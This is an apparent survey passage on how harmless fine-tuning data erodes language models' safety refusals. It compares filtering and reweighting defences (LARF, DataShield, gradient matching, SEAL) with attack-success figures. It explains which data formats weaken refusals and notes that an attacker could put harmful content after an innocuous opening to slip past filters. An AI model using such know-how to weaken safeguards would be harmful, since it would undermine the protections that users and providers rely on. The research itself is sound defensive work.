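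The lowest-scored examples are the ones that matter to a defender, and their effect differed between the two datasets. Fine-tuning on Alpaca's lowest-scored examples left the model almost as safe as before. Dolly's led to a higher average ASR than random examples did, although the spreads overlap.

Selecting by hidden states took less compute but was less dependable. It worked best on Alpaca, was much less effective on Dolly and failed on GSM8K, where fine-tuning on the 100 problems ranked riskiest led to an attack success rate of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for the 100 ranked safest.

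The examples selected from Alpaca with the 7B model also weakened other models. After training on the top 100 by the two-anchor score, ASR was 61.8% for Llama-2-13B-Chat (compared with 28.8% after training on random examples), 43.3% for Llama 3 8B (25.9%) and 48.8% for Gemma 7B (34.2%). Customers of closed models cannot compute gradients on the provider's model, but they could score their data with an open one and get at least a rough warning.

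The choice of anchors made a large difference. When ten examples of hate speech replaced the illegal-activity anchors, fine-tuning on the 100 top-ranked examples led to an attack success rate of 40.2%, compared with 11.1% for the bottom 100. With only five harmful examples as anchors, the top 100 led to a rate of 17.1%, not far above random selection. A defender would have to try several anchor sets before trusting a ranking.

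### Lists, bullet points and arithmetic

When He and colleagues read the selected examples, they found ordinary requests in a few recurring formats. Every top Alpaca example selected by hidden states had a list or bullet points as its answer, such as five ways to motivate yourself. Of the top 100 by the two-anchor score, 45 asked for a list, and many others asked for a multi-step process or a choice of several items. About half of the top Dolly examples had answers that began as a list. With the hate-speech anchors, 32 of the top 100 Alpaca examples were math problems or unit conversions, some as simple as 2 + 6.

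The team then tested the formats separately from the score. They used keywords such as "Give a list of" and "Calculate" to pick 100 random list examples and 100 random mathematics examples from Alpaca. ASR was 39.4% after training on the lists and 56.3% after training on the mathematics, compared with 13.0% for random examples of every kind. In the most direct test, they kept 100 random examples but rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start, and ASR rose to 55.5%. Since the requests were the same and the content of the answers nearly the same, this is good evidence that the list format itself raises ASR.

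Their tentative explanation is that an aligned model's safety depends heavily on the first few words of its answer. A model that has just learned to open with "1." is less likely to open with "I'm sorry", and once it has written "1.", it is more likely to answer a harmful request than to refuse it. The fine-tuned models' answers fit this account, since they began with a numbered first step when asked how to steal someone's identity.

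The test set may exaggerate the danger of lists, though. Many AdvBench requests ask for step-by-step instructions or a tutorial, so they call for the format the model was just fine-tuned on. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 Alpaca instructions rewritten to ask for either a list or a poem. For both styles, ASR rose sharply when the harmful requests used the same style as the training data. A test made up of blunt requests for instructions would therefore miss much of the damage from a poetry dataset.

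Similar style cannot explain the mathematics examples, because AdvBench contains nothing like a unit conversion. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) examined which examples a newer gradient-based filter removed from Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples. The filter removed 19.4% of one set of school-level word problems but only 7.9% of a set of harder mathematics. It was also more likely to remove simple requests to write a Python function than problems that required setting up differential equations. The researchers suggest that direct answers may reinforce a general habit of immediate compliance. Brevity alone doesn't explain which examples the filter removed, since they were clearly shorter than the kept ones in only 6 of the collection's 11 major subsets. The researchers stress that all these patterns are only correlations.

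Later work supports the link with lists. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LARF, a filter that compares hidden states at a single layer. Depending on the model, between 52% and 87% of the 1,000 Alpaca examples it ranked as riskiest had point-by-point answers, compared with 28% of the whole dataset. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) reports that changing the structure of answers can shift a model's safety after fine-tuning, but describes format as only one of the factors. Consistent with this, He and colleagues found that random lists did less damage than the examples with the highest scores. A later paper, *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, also links the damage to statistical outliers within harmless datasets.

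### What removing them would take from a customer

Removing every point-by-point answer would cut more than a quarter of Alpaca. This might be tolerable for a general instruction dataset, since many of the lists resemble one another. But some customers need the risky formats for their task. A customer who sells a recipe assistant or a troubleshooting guide wants numbered steps, and a maths tutor's fine-tuning data is all mathematics.

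He et al. scored the examples in GSM8K, a dataset made up entirely of math word problems. They then trained Llama 2 on 100 of them at a time and measured its accuracy on 500 test problems.

| Training data | ASR (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 18.4 |
| 100 random problems | 41.0 ± 17.5 | 21.0 ± 1.4 |
| Top 100 | 53.4 ± 4.0 | 21.0 ± 2.0 |
| Bottom 100 | 19.4 ± 16.0 | 19.2 ± 1.7 |

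The team concludes that the lowest-scored problems are much less harmful and still useful. The drop in ASR is large, but the evidence for usefulness is weak. Random problems raised accuracy by 2.6 points and the lowest-scored ones by 0.8, and both gains are so small that the experiment could hardly have detected a loss of usefulness. In the mixing experiments by Lyu's team, training the same model on all of GSM8K for six epochs raised accuracy by about 13 points. A test with 100 examples cannot establish how much of that gain would remain after filtering, which a customer would need to know. Training on even the lowest-scored problems also left the model far less safe than it had been.

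The 41% for random problems also depends on the training settings. Eiras and colleagues found that Llama 2 stayed safe after an ordinary epoch on GSM8K, whereas He and colleagues used small batches and trained on the same 100 problems five times. When He and colleagues trained on the top 100 problems, a batch size of 50 did much less damage than 10 or 20. A customer with a maths dataset might therefore protect refusals better by using larger batches than by deleting problems.

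Customers who need lists could also keep them and add safety examples in the same format. Xiao and colleagues found that adding a small number of safety examples in the styles of the fine-tuning data preserved refusals better than five existing defences. This is similar to the rewriting that Eiras's team proposed, and it leaves the customer's data unchanged.

Scoring also takes computing time. Li and colleagues needed three hours on four A100 GPUs to compute the gradients for Alpaca with Llama 3.1, while their own filter took half an hour on one A100.

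### The ranking on newer models

Two later papers repeated the test on newer models, using 1,000 examples instead of 100. In the DataShield study, Zhang and colleagues trained three models with LoRA for three epochs on examples from Alpaca or Dolly, then measured the attack success rate on DirectHarm4.

| Model | Dataset | Original (%) | Random (%) | Top 1,000 (%) | Bottom 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
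| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Alpaca | 12.75 | 36.75 | 51.25 | 30.00 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Dolly | 12.75 | 37.00 | 79.25 | 55.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alpaca | 11.00 | 26.25 | 28.50 | 4.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Dolly | 11.00 | 21.50 | 75.75 | 31.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alpaca | 9.50 | 26.25 | 37.25 | 12.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Dolly | 9.50 | 26.75 | 72.50 | 46.50 |

In every row, the top-scored examples did more damage than the lowest-scored ones, so the score does give some information about risk. But the lowest-scored Dolly examples, which should have been the safest, led to a higher ASR than random examples on every model, as He and colleagues had found with Llama 2. The random baseline is uncertain, since Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 50% to 55% for random Dolly examples on the same three models. Against that baseline, the lowest-scored examples might be no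 worse than average, but fine-tuning on them would still leave the model answering three to five times as many harmful requests as before.

The top-ranked examples gave the weakest result for Llama 3.1 on Alpaca. In this setting, Zhang's team found almost no difference between top-scored and random examples. Li and colleagues found that training on the top 1,000 examples led to a lower attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4 than training on random ones, 11.0% compared with 22.5%, which reverses the expected order. The same reversal appeared on two other sets of harmful requests.

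Both teams blame the restriction to the first ten tokens. Zhang et al. argue that much of the risk signal in long answers comes later. Li et al. add that an attacker could write answers that start innocuously and put the harmful part after the opening. He et al. chose ten tokens because they found gradients from the start of the answer more informative, and ten tokens worked better than five in their comparison. They do not report a comparison with whole answers, so the two teams' explanation is plausible but untested.

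All of these experiments train on a small subset from one end of the ranking. He and colleagues never trained on a dataset with the risky part removed, which is what a filter would produce. Their results show that some harmless examples are much more dangerous than others, but not that removing them would make the dataset safe. Thousands of moderately risky examples might remain, and nobody had measured the middle of the ranking.

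Later teams have tested filters by removing the examples they flag, and the two-anchor score did poorly when Reddy and colleagues tested it this way on Tulu 3. They removed the top-scored fifth, trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the rest, and attacked them with automatically optimised jailbreaks. Compared with training on the full dataset, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 1 to 3 points in three models and rose slightly in the fourth. With a jailbreak that spreads the request over a conversation, ASR changed by a point or less. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 33.4% to 23.5% and over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, but neither fell by more than 2 points in the other models. Unlike a typical customer's file, Tulu 3 contains many refusals, so training on it both teaches and erodes safety. Filtering may therefore help less there than on purely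 harmless data.

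## Removing the riskiest fifth of Alpaca and Dolly

A provider using a filter would delete the riskiest examples and fine-tune on the rest. Researchers have tested this on Alpaca and Dolly with two newer filters, LARF and DataShield, which score examples by the model's hidden states instead of its gradients. Both teams remove a fifth of the data. They took that proportion from *SEAL* (2024), a method that learns a weight for each example, not from a measurement of how much of a dataset is risky.

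### LARF

LARF first looks for the layer with the most influence on refusals. Li and colleagues had an uncensored model write 110 harmless instructions with dangerous-sounding verbs, as in "kill time". Aligned models refuse some of these by mistake, and small changes inside the network easily shift the number of refusals. For each layer $l$ from the 11th onwards, the team multiplied the attention and feed-forward weights by $1+\alpha$ and counted the refusals, $c_l^+$. They then multiplied the original weights by $1-\alpha$ and counted again, $c_l^-$. The layer's sensitivity is

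$$k_l = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c_l^+(\alpha) - c_l^-(\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

In Llama 3, layer 13 had the highest value, 370. That corresponds to 37 more refusals with the layer strengthened by 10% than with it weakened by 10%, or 74 more at 20%. Layer 13 was also the most sensitive in Llama 3.1, and layer 18 was in Qwen2.5.

LARF then takes the hidden state $r$ of an example's last token at the chosen layer and compares it with two averages. One comes from 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the other from the same requests with refusals:

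$$\text{score} = \cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}}).$$

This is the refusal score from DataRx with the sign reversed, taken at one layer instead of averaged over all layers. The method removes the examples with the highest scores.

Li's team drew 10,000 examples from each of three specialised datasets (programming, medicine and mathematics), removed the 2,000 with the highest scores from each, and fine-tuned three models on the rest with LoRA. As a control, they removed 2,000 examples at random. GPT-4o judged the answers to DirectHarm4, and only the worst rating counted as a successful attack. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) after random removal, then after removal with LARF.

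| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (%) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (%) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (Magicoder) | 28.00 → 22.00 | 14.50 → 10.25 | 37.50 → 31.50 |
| Medicine (PubMedQA) | 29.25 → 28.75 | 11.00 → 10.25 | 25.75 → 20.50 |
| Mathematics (MetaMath) | 18.75 → 18.00 | 14.50 → 14.50 | 26.25 → 25.50 |

The average improvement was 2.7 points, and in five of the nine cases it was less than one point. Results on medical data were similar in three larger models of 32 to 72 billion parameters, where ASR fell by 0.5 to 6 points. Task scores stayed within 0.7 points of those after random removal, so LARF did not single out the examples most useful for the task. The experiment did not include a run on the full data, so we cannot tell what a customer loses by training on 8,000 examples instead of 10,000. Li and colleagues conclude that filtering data cannot fully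 prevent the loss of safety.

### DataShield

Zhang and colleagues based DataShield on their finding that benign fine-tuning makes a model more compliant without stopping it from recognising harmful requests. They start with 100 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer and a refusal, and average the hidden states over the tokens of every answer. The compliance direction at layer $l$ is the difference between the two group averages,

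$$v_l = \bar h_l^{\text{comply}} - \bar h_l^{\text{refuse}}.$$

To choose a layer, they measure how cleanly this direction separates the two kinds of answer:

$$\text{CAS}(l) = \frac{v_l^\top S_l^{\text{between}} v_l}{v_l^\top \big(S_l^{\text{between}} + S_l^{\text{within}}\big) v_l}.$$

Here $S_l^{\text{between}}$ measures how far apart the averages of the two groups are, and $S_l^{\text{within}}$ measures how much answers of the same kind differ from one another. The score approaches 1 when nearly all the variation along $v_l$ is between compliance and refusal. Selecting layers by this score gave 14, 14 and 19 for Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Each is one higher than the layer selected by LARF, but the two papers may number the same layers differently.

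The shift score of a training example is how much further its answer lies along the compliance direction than the model's own answer to the same prompt:

$$\text{shift} = \big(h(y^{\text{dataset}}) - h(y^{\text{own}})\big)\cdot v,$$

with $v$ scaled to length 1. Suppose that hidden states have two coordinates, that $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, and that the model's own answers to two prompts both lie at (1, 1).

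- **A long list of ideas** in the dataset lies at (2, 3). The difference is (1, 2), so the shift is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2.
- **A name copied out of a passage** lies at (1, 1.5). The difference is (0, 0.5), so the shift is 0.4.

DataShield would remove the list first.

Generating the model's own answer to every prompt is slow, so DataShield uses the hidden state at the prompt's last token instead. Zhang's team checked this shortcut on seven datasets and found a correlation above 0.9 between the average score and GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the answers were. However, the check included both answers and refusals, which are easy to tell apart. A harmless dataset contains almost only answers, and the correlation does not test how well the shortcut ranks those against one another, which is harder.

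### The removal experiment

To compare the methods directly, Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 examples from each dataset. For each method, they removed the 2,000 examples it ranked riskiest and fine-tuned on the rest with LoRA for three epochs, at a learning rate of 1e-4. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gradient matching is the two-anchor score of He and colleagues.

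| Training data | Alpaca, DirectHarm4 (%) | Alpaca, HarmBench (%) | Dolly, DirectHarm4 (%) | Dolly, HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.00 | 9.50 | 11.00 | 9.50 |
| All 10,000 examples | 61.75 | 47.50 | 80.50 | 80.00 |
| Gradient matching | 52.00 | 34.00 | 71.50 | 70.50 |
| LARF | 39.50 | 18.00 | 50.25 | 52.00 |
| DataShield | 32.50 | 14.50 | 47.00 | 37.50 |

On DirectHarm4, DataShield undid 58% of the damage from Alpaca and 48% of the damage from Dolly. LARF undid 44% in both cases. Even with DataShield, the model answered three to four times as many harmful requests as before fine-tuning.

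Both filters clearly did better than gradient matching, but DataShield's lead over LARF is less certain. On DirectHarm4, the lead was 7 points with Alpaca and 3 with Dolly. The paper doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so gaps this size could come from the random seed alone. The 14-point lead on HarmBench after training on Dolly is harder to attribute to chance.

The paper has similar tables for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but some of their figures cannot be right. After training on Dolly filtered with GradSafe, another gradient-based method, the two models have identical ASRs on all three test sets. Llama 3's figures with gradient matching are also identical to Qwen's with no filtering. Someone probably copied rows by mistake. For Llama 3 on Alpaca, training on all 10,000 examples gave an ASR of 23.75%, while another table in the paper gives 36.75% for only 1,000 random ones.

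The model labels may also be wrong. The original models' scores closely match those in the LARF paper only if the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 labels are swapped. The table above might therefore describe Llama 3, but the comparison between filters would still hold.

### Removing a random fifth

Training on fewer examples might weaken refusals less, regardless of which examples are removed. Zhang's team did not remove a random fifth for comparison, but Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) did. Their paper is also called *DataShield*, but it describes a different method. Their filter averages risk scores from three models and represents safe and unsafe answers by 16 directions each instead of one.

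They fine-tuned four models of 4 to 27 billion parameters on Alpaca or Dolly with LoRA for one epoch. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the two worst ratings counted as successful attacks. These are the average ASRs of the four models on HarmBench:

| Fifth removed | Alpaca (%) | Dolly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 55.7 |
| Random | 46.4 | 46.8 |
| Gradient matching | 32.6 | 33.9 |
| LARF | 27.6 | 29.4 |
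| Wu's filter | 18.4 | 17.9 |

Random removal lowered average ASR by 3 points on Alpaca and 9 on Dolly. The largest drop was in Gemma 2 27B on Dolly, from 63.2% to 49.8%, so training on less data can itself lower ASR. But LARF lowered the averages by 22 and 26 points, so most of its effect came from choosing the right examples to remove. The Llama 3.1 experiment had no random-removal control, but its reductions were about as large as LARF's here, so the smaller dataset probably doesn't account for them.

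Reddy and colleagues found the same on Tulu 3 with their own gradient-based filter. In three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, removing the fifth of the data that the filter ranked riskiest lowered the success rate of optimised jailbreaks by 7 to 11 points, while removing a random fifth left it unchanged or slightly higher.

Answer length could also explain the results on Alpaca and Dolly. LARF and Zhang's DataShield tend to remove long answers, so they cut much more text than a random filter that removes the same number of examples. The experiments do not rule this explanation out, because none of the papers compares its filter with one that just deletes the longest fifth. Length is a less likely explanation on Tulu 3, where in most subsets the examples Reddy's team removed were no longer than the ones they kept.

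### How the risk is spread

Filtering looks far more effective when a model trains only on the examples ranked safest. Zhang's team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the lowest DataShield scores and measured an ASR of 0.75% on DirectHarm4, compared with 11% for the original model. Doing the same with Dolly gave 3.25%. Li's team had similar results using LARF on Alpaca, with ASR falling below 1% in all three models.

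Removing the riskiest 2,000 of 10,000 examples left ASR at 32.5% for Alpaca and 47% for Dolly, so the other 8,000 must together carry a good deal of risk. If a small group of bad examples were responsible for all of it, ASR should have fallen close to 11% here as well.

Part of the difference is the amount of training. A run on 1,000 examples makes an eighth as many updates to the weights as a run on 8,000. Increasing the number of random, unfiltered examples from 1,000 to 10,000 raised ASR from 26% to 62% on Alpaca and from 22% to 81% on Dolly. A very low ASR after training on 1,000 selected examples therefore doesn't mean that a larger set of equally mild examples would be as safe.

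Removing more of the data helps, with diminishing returns. Wu's team varied the share that their filter removed and measured ASR on HarmBench for Phi-3-medium, a model from Microsoft:

| Share removed | Random (%) | Wu's filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73.4 | 38.2 |
| 40% | 64.6 | 18.4 |
| 60% | 59.1 | 11.7 |
| 80% | 46.8 | 8.4 |

The riskiest tenth of the examples causes a disproportionate share of the damage, and the remaining damage is spread across many examples that each contribute a little. A provider could get ASR below 10% here only by removing most of the customer's data, and the team did not report how helpful the model was at these higher removal rates.

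Reddy and colleagues found that removing a fifth of Tulu 3 lowered the attack success rate against a Llama model with 1 billion parameters from 38% to 30%, but removing two-fifths left it at 39%. They suggest that at some point the filter starts to delete examples that support safety. Even when it removed only a fifth of the dataset, it deleted about 40% of the examples in two subsets that include refusals of harmful requests. A provider who combines filtering with mixing should therefore filter the customer's file first and add the safety examples afterwards.

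Harmless data can push ASR below the original model's, perhaps because the examples ranked safest are mostly short and some resemble refusals. Wu and colleagues print one low-risk Dolly example in which the answer to a question about recurring dreams is that it comes from a computer model, which does not dream. Training on many answers like this could make a model more reserved in general. Neither the LARF paper nor Zhang's tests for over-refusal, so some of the apparent safety gain may be reluctance to answer anything unusual.

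### Why a harmful-content classifier ranks harmless data poorly

Many providers already run a content classifier, so using it for this job too would be convenient. Zhang's team tried Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that estimates the probability that an exchange is unsafe. They ranked both datasets by that probability and trained on 1,000 examples from either end. The table gives ASR on DirectHarm4.

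| Model | Dataset | Random 1,000 (%) | Top 1,000 (%) | Bottom 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Alpaca | 36.75 | 43.75 | 18.75 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Dolly | 37.00 | 82.50 | 66.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alpaca | 26.25 | 40.25 | 18.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Dolly | 21.50 | 40.75 | 55.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alpaca | 26.25 | 44.25 | 27.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Dolly | 26.75 | 80.00 | 51.00 |

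The examples to which the classifier gave the highest probabilities did more damage than random ones, so its high probabilities are somewhat informative, but its low ones are much less so. The Dolly examples it rated safest left every model with an ASR above 50%, and in Llama 3.1 they did more damage than those it rated riskiest. The 1,000 Dolly examples that DataShield scored safest left ASR between 2% and 10%.

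According to Zhang and colleagues, Llama Guard's training data does not cover harmless text well enough for it to measure this kind of risk. A content classifier also has almost nothing to flag in a harmless file, so small differences in probability probably reflect how sensitive the topic is. The study also used Llama Guard to judge the attacks. It could recognise harmful answers, but could not identify which harmless examples would lead a model to write them.

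A more elaborate content judge did no better on Tulu 3. Reddy's team had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rate every example from 0 to 5 against a detailed safety rubric. Removing the worst-rated fifth changed the attack success rate (ASR) under optimised jailbreaks by at most 3 percentage points. Removing the worst-rated two-fifths raised ASR from 38% to 43% in the one model they tested.

### What the customer loses

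Zhang's team report only safety results for their removal experiment, so any loss of helpfulness has to be estimated from what the filter removes. Dolly's type labels for each example make this fairly easy. Brainstorming and open-ended questions were heavily over-represented among the 1,000 examples with the highest shift scores. The 1,000 lowest-scoring examples were mostly classification, questions about a supplied passage, and information extraction. The pattern was the same in all three models.

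One high-risk example is a long, emotional answer to a parenting question, while a low-risk one confirms in two short sentences that cats do not have wings. A few high-risk examples are not entirely benign, such as advice on faking a fever with a light bulb to skip school.

High-risk answers are also long. When Li and colleagues ranked Dolly's answers by risk using Llama 3.1, the 1,000 riskiest averaged 269 tokens, compared with 75 for the whole dataset and 19 for the 1,000 least risky. Those 1,000 answers are about 7% of Dolly's examples but contain roughly a quarter of its answer text, and removing the riskiest fifth would remove an even larger share.

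The number of useful examples the filter removes therefore depends on the product. It would remove few for a model that pulls names and dates out of contracts, but many for a writing assistant or a tool for generating ideas. The tests in the LARF paper would not reveal this loss, because they measure performance on programming, medical questions with fixed answers, and mathematics.

Wu's team measured general helpfulness as the share of instructions on which GPT-4o preferred the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model's. Removing a fifth of the data lowered this share by 0.4 to 3 points. But in all eight combinations of model and dataset, the score after filtering with LARF is exactly 0.3 points below the score after random removal. This is suspicious, because separately trained models are unlikely to produce such a constant gap. With Gemini as the judge, the order of the methods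 changes, and in one case random removal scores higher than training on all the data. These figures are consistent with a small average drop in helpfulness but can't establish its size.

Over-refusal is probably a smaller concern for filtering than for mixing, since filtering adds no refusals to the data. The best evidence comes from Reddy and colleagues, who measured how often four models refused harmless OR-Bench prompts. After training on their filtered data, the refusal rate was between 4 points lower and 2 points higher than after training on all of Tulu 3.

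### Time needed to rank the examples

Zhang and colleagues timed each method on 10,000 Alpaca examples with Llama 3, using Nvidia L40 graphics cards.

| Method | Hours | Cards |
|---|---|---|
| LARF | 0.17 | 1 |
| DataShield | 0.50 | 1 |
| Gradient matching | 3.50 | 1 |
| GradSafe | 6.50 | 1 |
| SEAL | 40.00 | 2 |

The paper criticises LARF because its search for a sensitive layer takes a lot of compute, yet LARF is the fastest method in the paper's own table. The search takes about 9,000 very short generations for a model with 32 layers, but a provider has to run it only once per model and then score the examples for each customer.

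Scoring examples with gradients can also be fast. Reddy's team scored all of Tulu 3, nearly a million examples, in about an hour on eight H100 cards by using a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters and computing gradients in its last four blocks. Removing the examples this model ranked riskiest also made the Llama and OLMo models safer.

Scores from one model are only a rough guide to the risk for another. When Wu and colleagues ranked the same data with four different models, the riskiest fifths from any two models shared on average about two-thirds of their examples on Alpaca and three-fifths on Dolly. Across the full rankings, the average rank correlation was only 0.08 on Alpaca and 0.22 on Dolly. A provider who scores a file with a small model can expect to catch many of the riskiest examples, but the order of the rest would depend largely on the model used.

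## Learning a weight for each training example

Filtering gives every example in the customer's file a weight of either 0 or 1. Reweighting allows values in between, so a provider can reduce a doubtful example's influence instead of deleting it. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes selection as the hard version of reweighting. It also warns that badly calibrated weights can make training unstable.

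LARF and DataShield compute their scores from a fixed formula. Other methods learn the weights by optimisation, or adjust them while the model trains. Most of these other methods are meant for files that contain some harmful examples, and their main results come from such files. The results relevant to a customer with harmless data come from smaller experiments.

### SEAL's two nested problems

In *SEAL*, Shen and colleagues look for the weights that would produce a fine-tuned model with a low loss on a set of safe examples. This involves two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is fine-tuning on the weighted customer data:

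$$\theta_\omega = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{w_1\,\ell(\theta; z_1) + \dots + w_N\,\ell(\theta; z_N)}{N}.$$

Here $z_1, \dots, z_N$ are the customer's examples, and $\ell$ is the loss averaged over the tokens of a response, so long answers count no more than short ones. Each example has one adjustable number $\omega_i$. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

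$$w_i = \frac{e^{\omega_i}}{e^{\omega_1} + \dots + e^{\omega_N}}.$$

The outer problem adjusts $\omega$ so that the resulting model $\theta_\omega$ has a low average loss on $M$ safe examples, $s_1, \dots, s_M$:

$$\min_\omega\; \frac{\ell(\theta_\omega; s_1) + \dots + \ell(\theta_\omega; s_M)}{M}.$$

Solving this exactly is impractical for a language model, because each change to the weights would require another fine-tuning run to see its effect. Shen's team therefore drops the requirement that the model be fully trained on the weighted data and adds a penalty for falling short. Write $L_{\text{safe}}$ for the outer loss and $L_\omega$ for the inner one. The problem becomes

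$$\min_{\omega,\theta}\; (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \gamma\Big(L_\omega(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_\omega(\theta')\Big),$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. Training can now update the model and the weights together in small steps.

This method trains two copies of the model. Both learn from the weighted customer data, and one also learns from the safe data. If the copy trained with safe data fits a customer example worse than the other copy does, learning that example probably conflicts with the safe data, so the method lowers the example's weight.

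A second copy takes a lot of memory, so the experiments use a cheaper variant without it. The variant assumes that a large model could fit every customer example almost perfectly. The second copy's loss would then be close to zero, and the remaining copy's loss alone can decide how far each weight falls. This can change the ranking, as three invented examples show:

| Example | Loss, copy with safe data | Loss, copy without | Difference |
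|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Everyday answer | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Unusual technical answer | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The full method would lower the weight of the harmful answer most. The variant that uses less compute would instead lower the weight of the technical answer most, because that answer is hard to predict, as are many answers in specialist files.

In the Llama 3 run, $\gamma$ started at 0 and rose by only 0.03 per epoch for three epochs, so the model learned almost entirely from the safe data. The ranking should therefore roughly measure how badly a model trained on the safe data predicts each customer example. Some of the lowest-ranked examples fit this interpretation, including an answer that helps a user train a dog to attack people and a harmless one stating that the European University Association is headquartered in Brussels.

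SEAL ranks the examples by learned weight, keeps a fixed share, usually the top 80%, and fine-tunes on those with equal weights. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the weights can concentrate on a few examples and leave the rest so close to zero that their order means little. That paper adds a term to control the concentration. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) also selects the examples with the largest weights, but it uses those weights in the final training run and learns them without the model to be fine-tuned.

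### SEAL's safety and helpfulness results

For the main test, Shen's team combined 90,000 everyday instructions from the SlimOrca dataset with 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges from Anthropic's red-teaming data. The red-teaming exchanges made up about a fifth of the combined data, and SEAL removed the same proportion of examples. The safe set contained another 112,000 SlimOrca examples, which are ordinary instructions, not refusals. A selector could therefore do well on this test just by distinguishing SlimOrca text from red-team dialogue.

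GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on the whole file. A win rate of 50% means no difference. HEx-PHI and Anthropic's HH test measure safety, although helpfulness also raises HH scores. The SlimOrca test measures helpfulness. One baseline, DSIR, keeps the examples whose wording most resembles the safe set. Another adds Bianchi's safety examples to the full file. In each cell, the first win rate is for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the second is for Merlinite-7B, a model derived from Mistral.

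| Method | HH (%) | HEx-PHI (%) | SlimOrca (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 50.8 / 60.0 | 56.3 / 50.0 | 50.8 / 55.0 |
| DSIR | 57.6 / 62.3 | 54.0 / 56.4 | 55.8 / 53.0 |
| Safety examples added | 58.0 / 64.4 | 64.5 / 62.9 | 54.2 / 53.6 |
| SEAL | 60.2 / 76.7 | 69.3 / 61.5 | 53.9 / 55.8 |
| SEAL + safety examples | 67.2 / 76.4 | 77.3 / 64.9 | 53.9 / 53.8 |

The paper's headline result is that SEAL beat random selection by 8.5 points for Llama 3 and 9.7 for Merlinite, averaged over three tests. Nearly all of that benefit was in safety. On the two safety tests, SEAL's average gain was 11 points for Llama 3 and 14 for Merlinite, while on the helpfulness test it was 3 points and less than 1.

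Win rates do not measure how many harmful requests a model answered. In the paper's sample comparison, both responses refuse to help with hacking a database, but the losing one mentions that tutorials exist online. Some wins may therefore reflect better refusals rather than more of them.

The ranking also mattered less when the team discarded more data. With only 20% of the file left, Merlinite's average safety win rate was 14 to 15 points above the break-even 50% with either SEAL's selection or a random one. Training the selector took 14 to 20 hours, even with a smaller model than the one being fine-tuned. Ordinary fine-tuning on the full file took 16 hours. SEAL was also by far the slowest method in the timings by Zhang and colleagues. A provider can reuse the selection when it trains other models on the same file, but it needs a new selection for each new customer's file.

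Shen's team ran one experiment on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 50,000 examples from OpenOrca, the larger collection behind SlimOrca, and removed a tenth of them.

| Tenth removed by | HH (%) | HEx-PHI (%) | SlimOrca (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.2 | 53.5 | 48.8 |
| DSIR | 48.6 | 51.4 | 49.5 |
| SEAL | 52.0 | 52.6 | 49.8 |

Shen's team describe SEAL's advantage as slight. Random removal did better than SEAL on HEx-PHI, the test most specific to safety. But that test has only 330 prompts, so chance can easily move a win rate by 3 points, and none of the differences on it is convincing.

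The choice of safe set may explain the weak result. The experiment used a cleaned version of Alpaca, one of the datasets that weaken refusals most. A model can predict Alpaca's answers very well and still comply with harmful requests, so the outer problem did little to train the selector to protect refusals. A safe set of refusals would be a more natural choice.

An independent test suggests that safe examples improve safety more when they are added to the training data than when they are used to weight the other examples. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a nine-to-one mix of GSM8K and openly harmful examples. With SEAL, 13% of the model's answers to HEx-PHI were safe. Mixing the safe examples into the unfiltered data instead raised this to 74%, with about the same accuracy on GSM8K.

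### Alternating between safety data and customer data

A provider can also vary the weights over time. *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) splits fine-tuning into alternating safety and customer phases. A safety phase gives the safety data a weight of 1 and the customer's data a weight of 0, and a customer phase reverses these weights. By default, a safety phase lasts 100 steps and a customer phase lasts 900.

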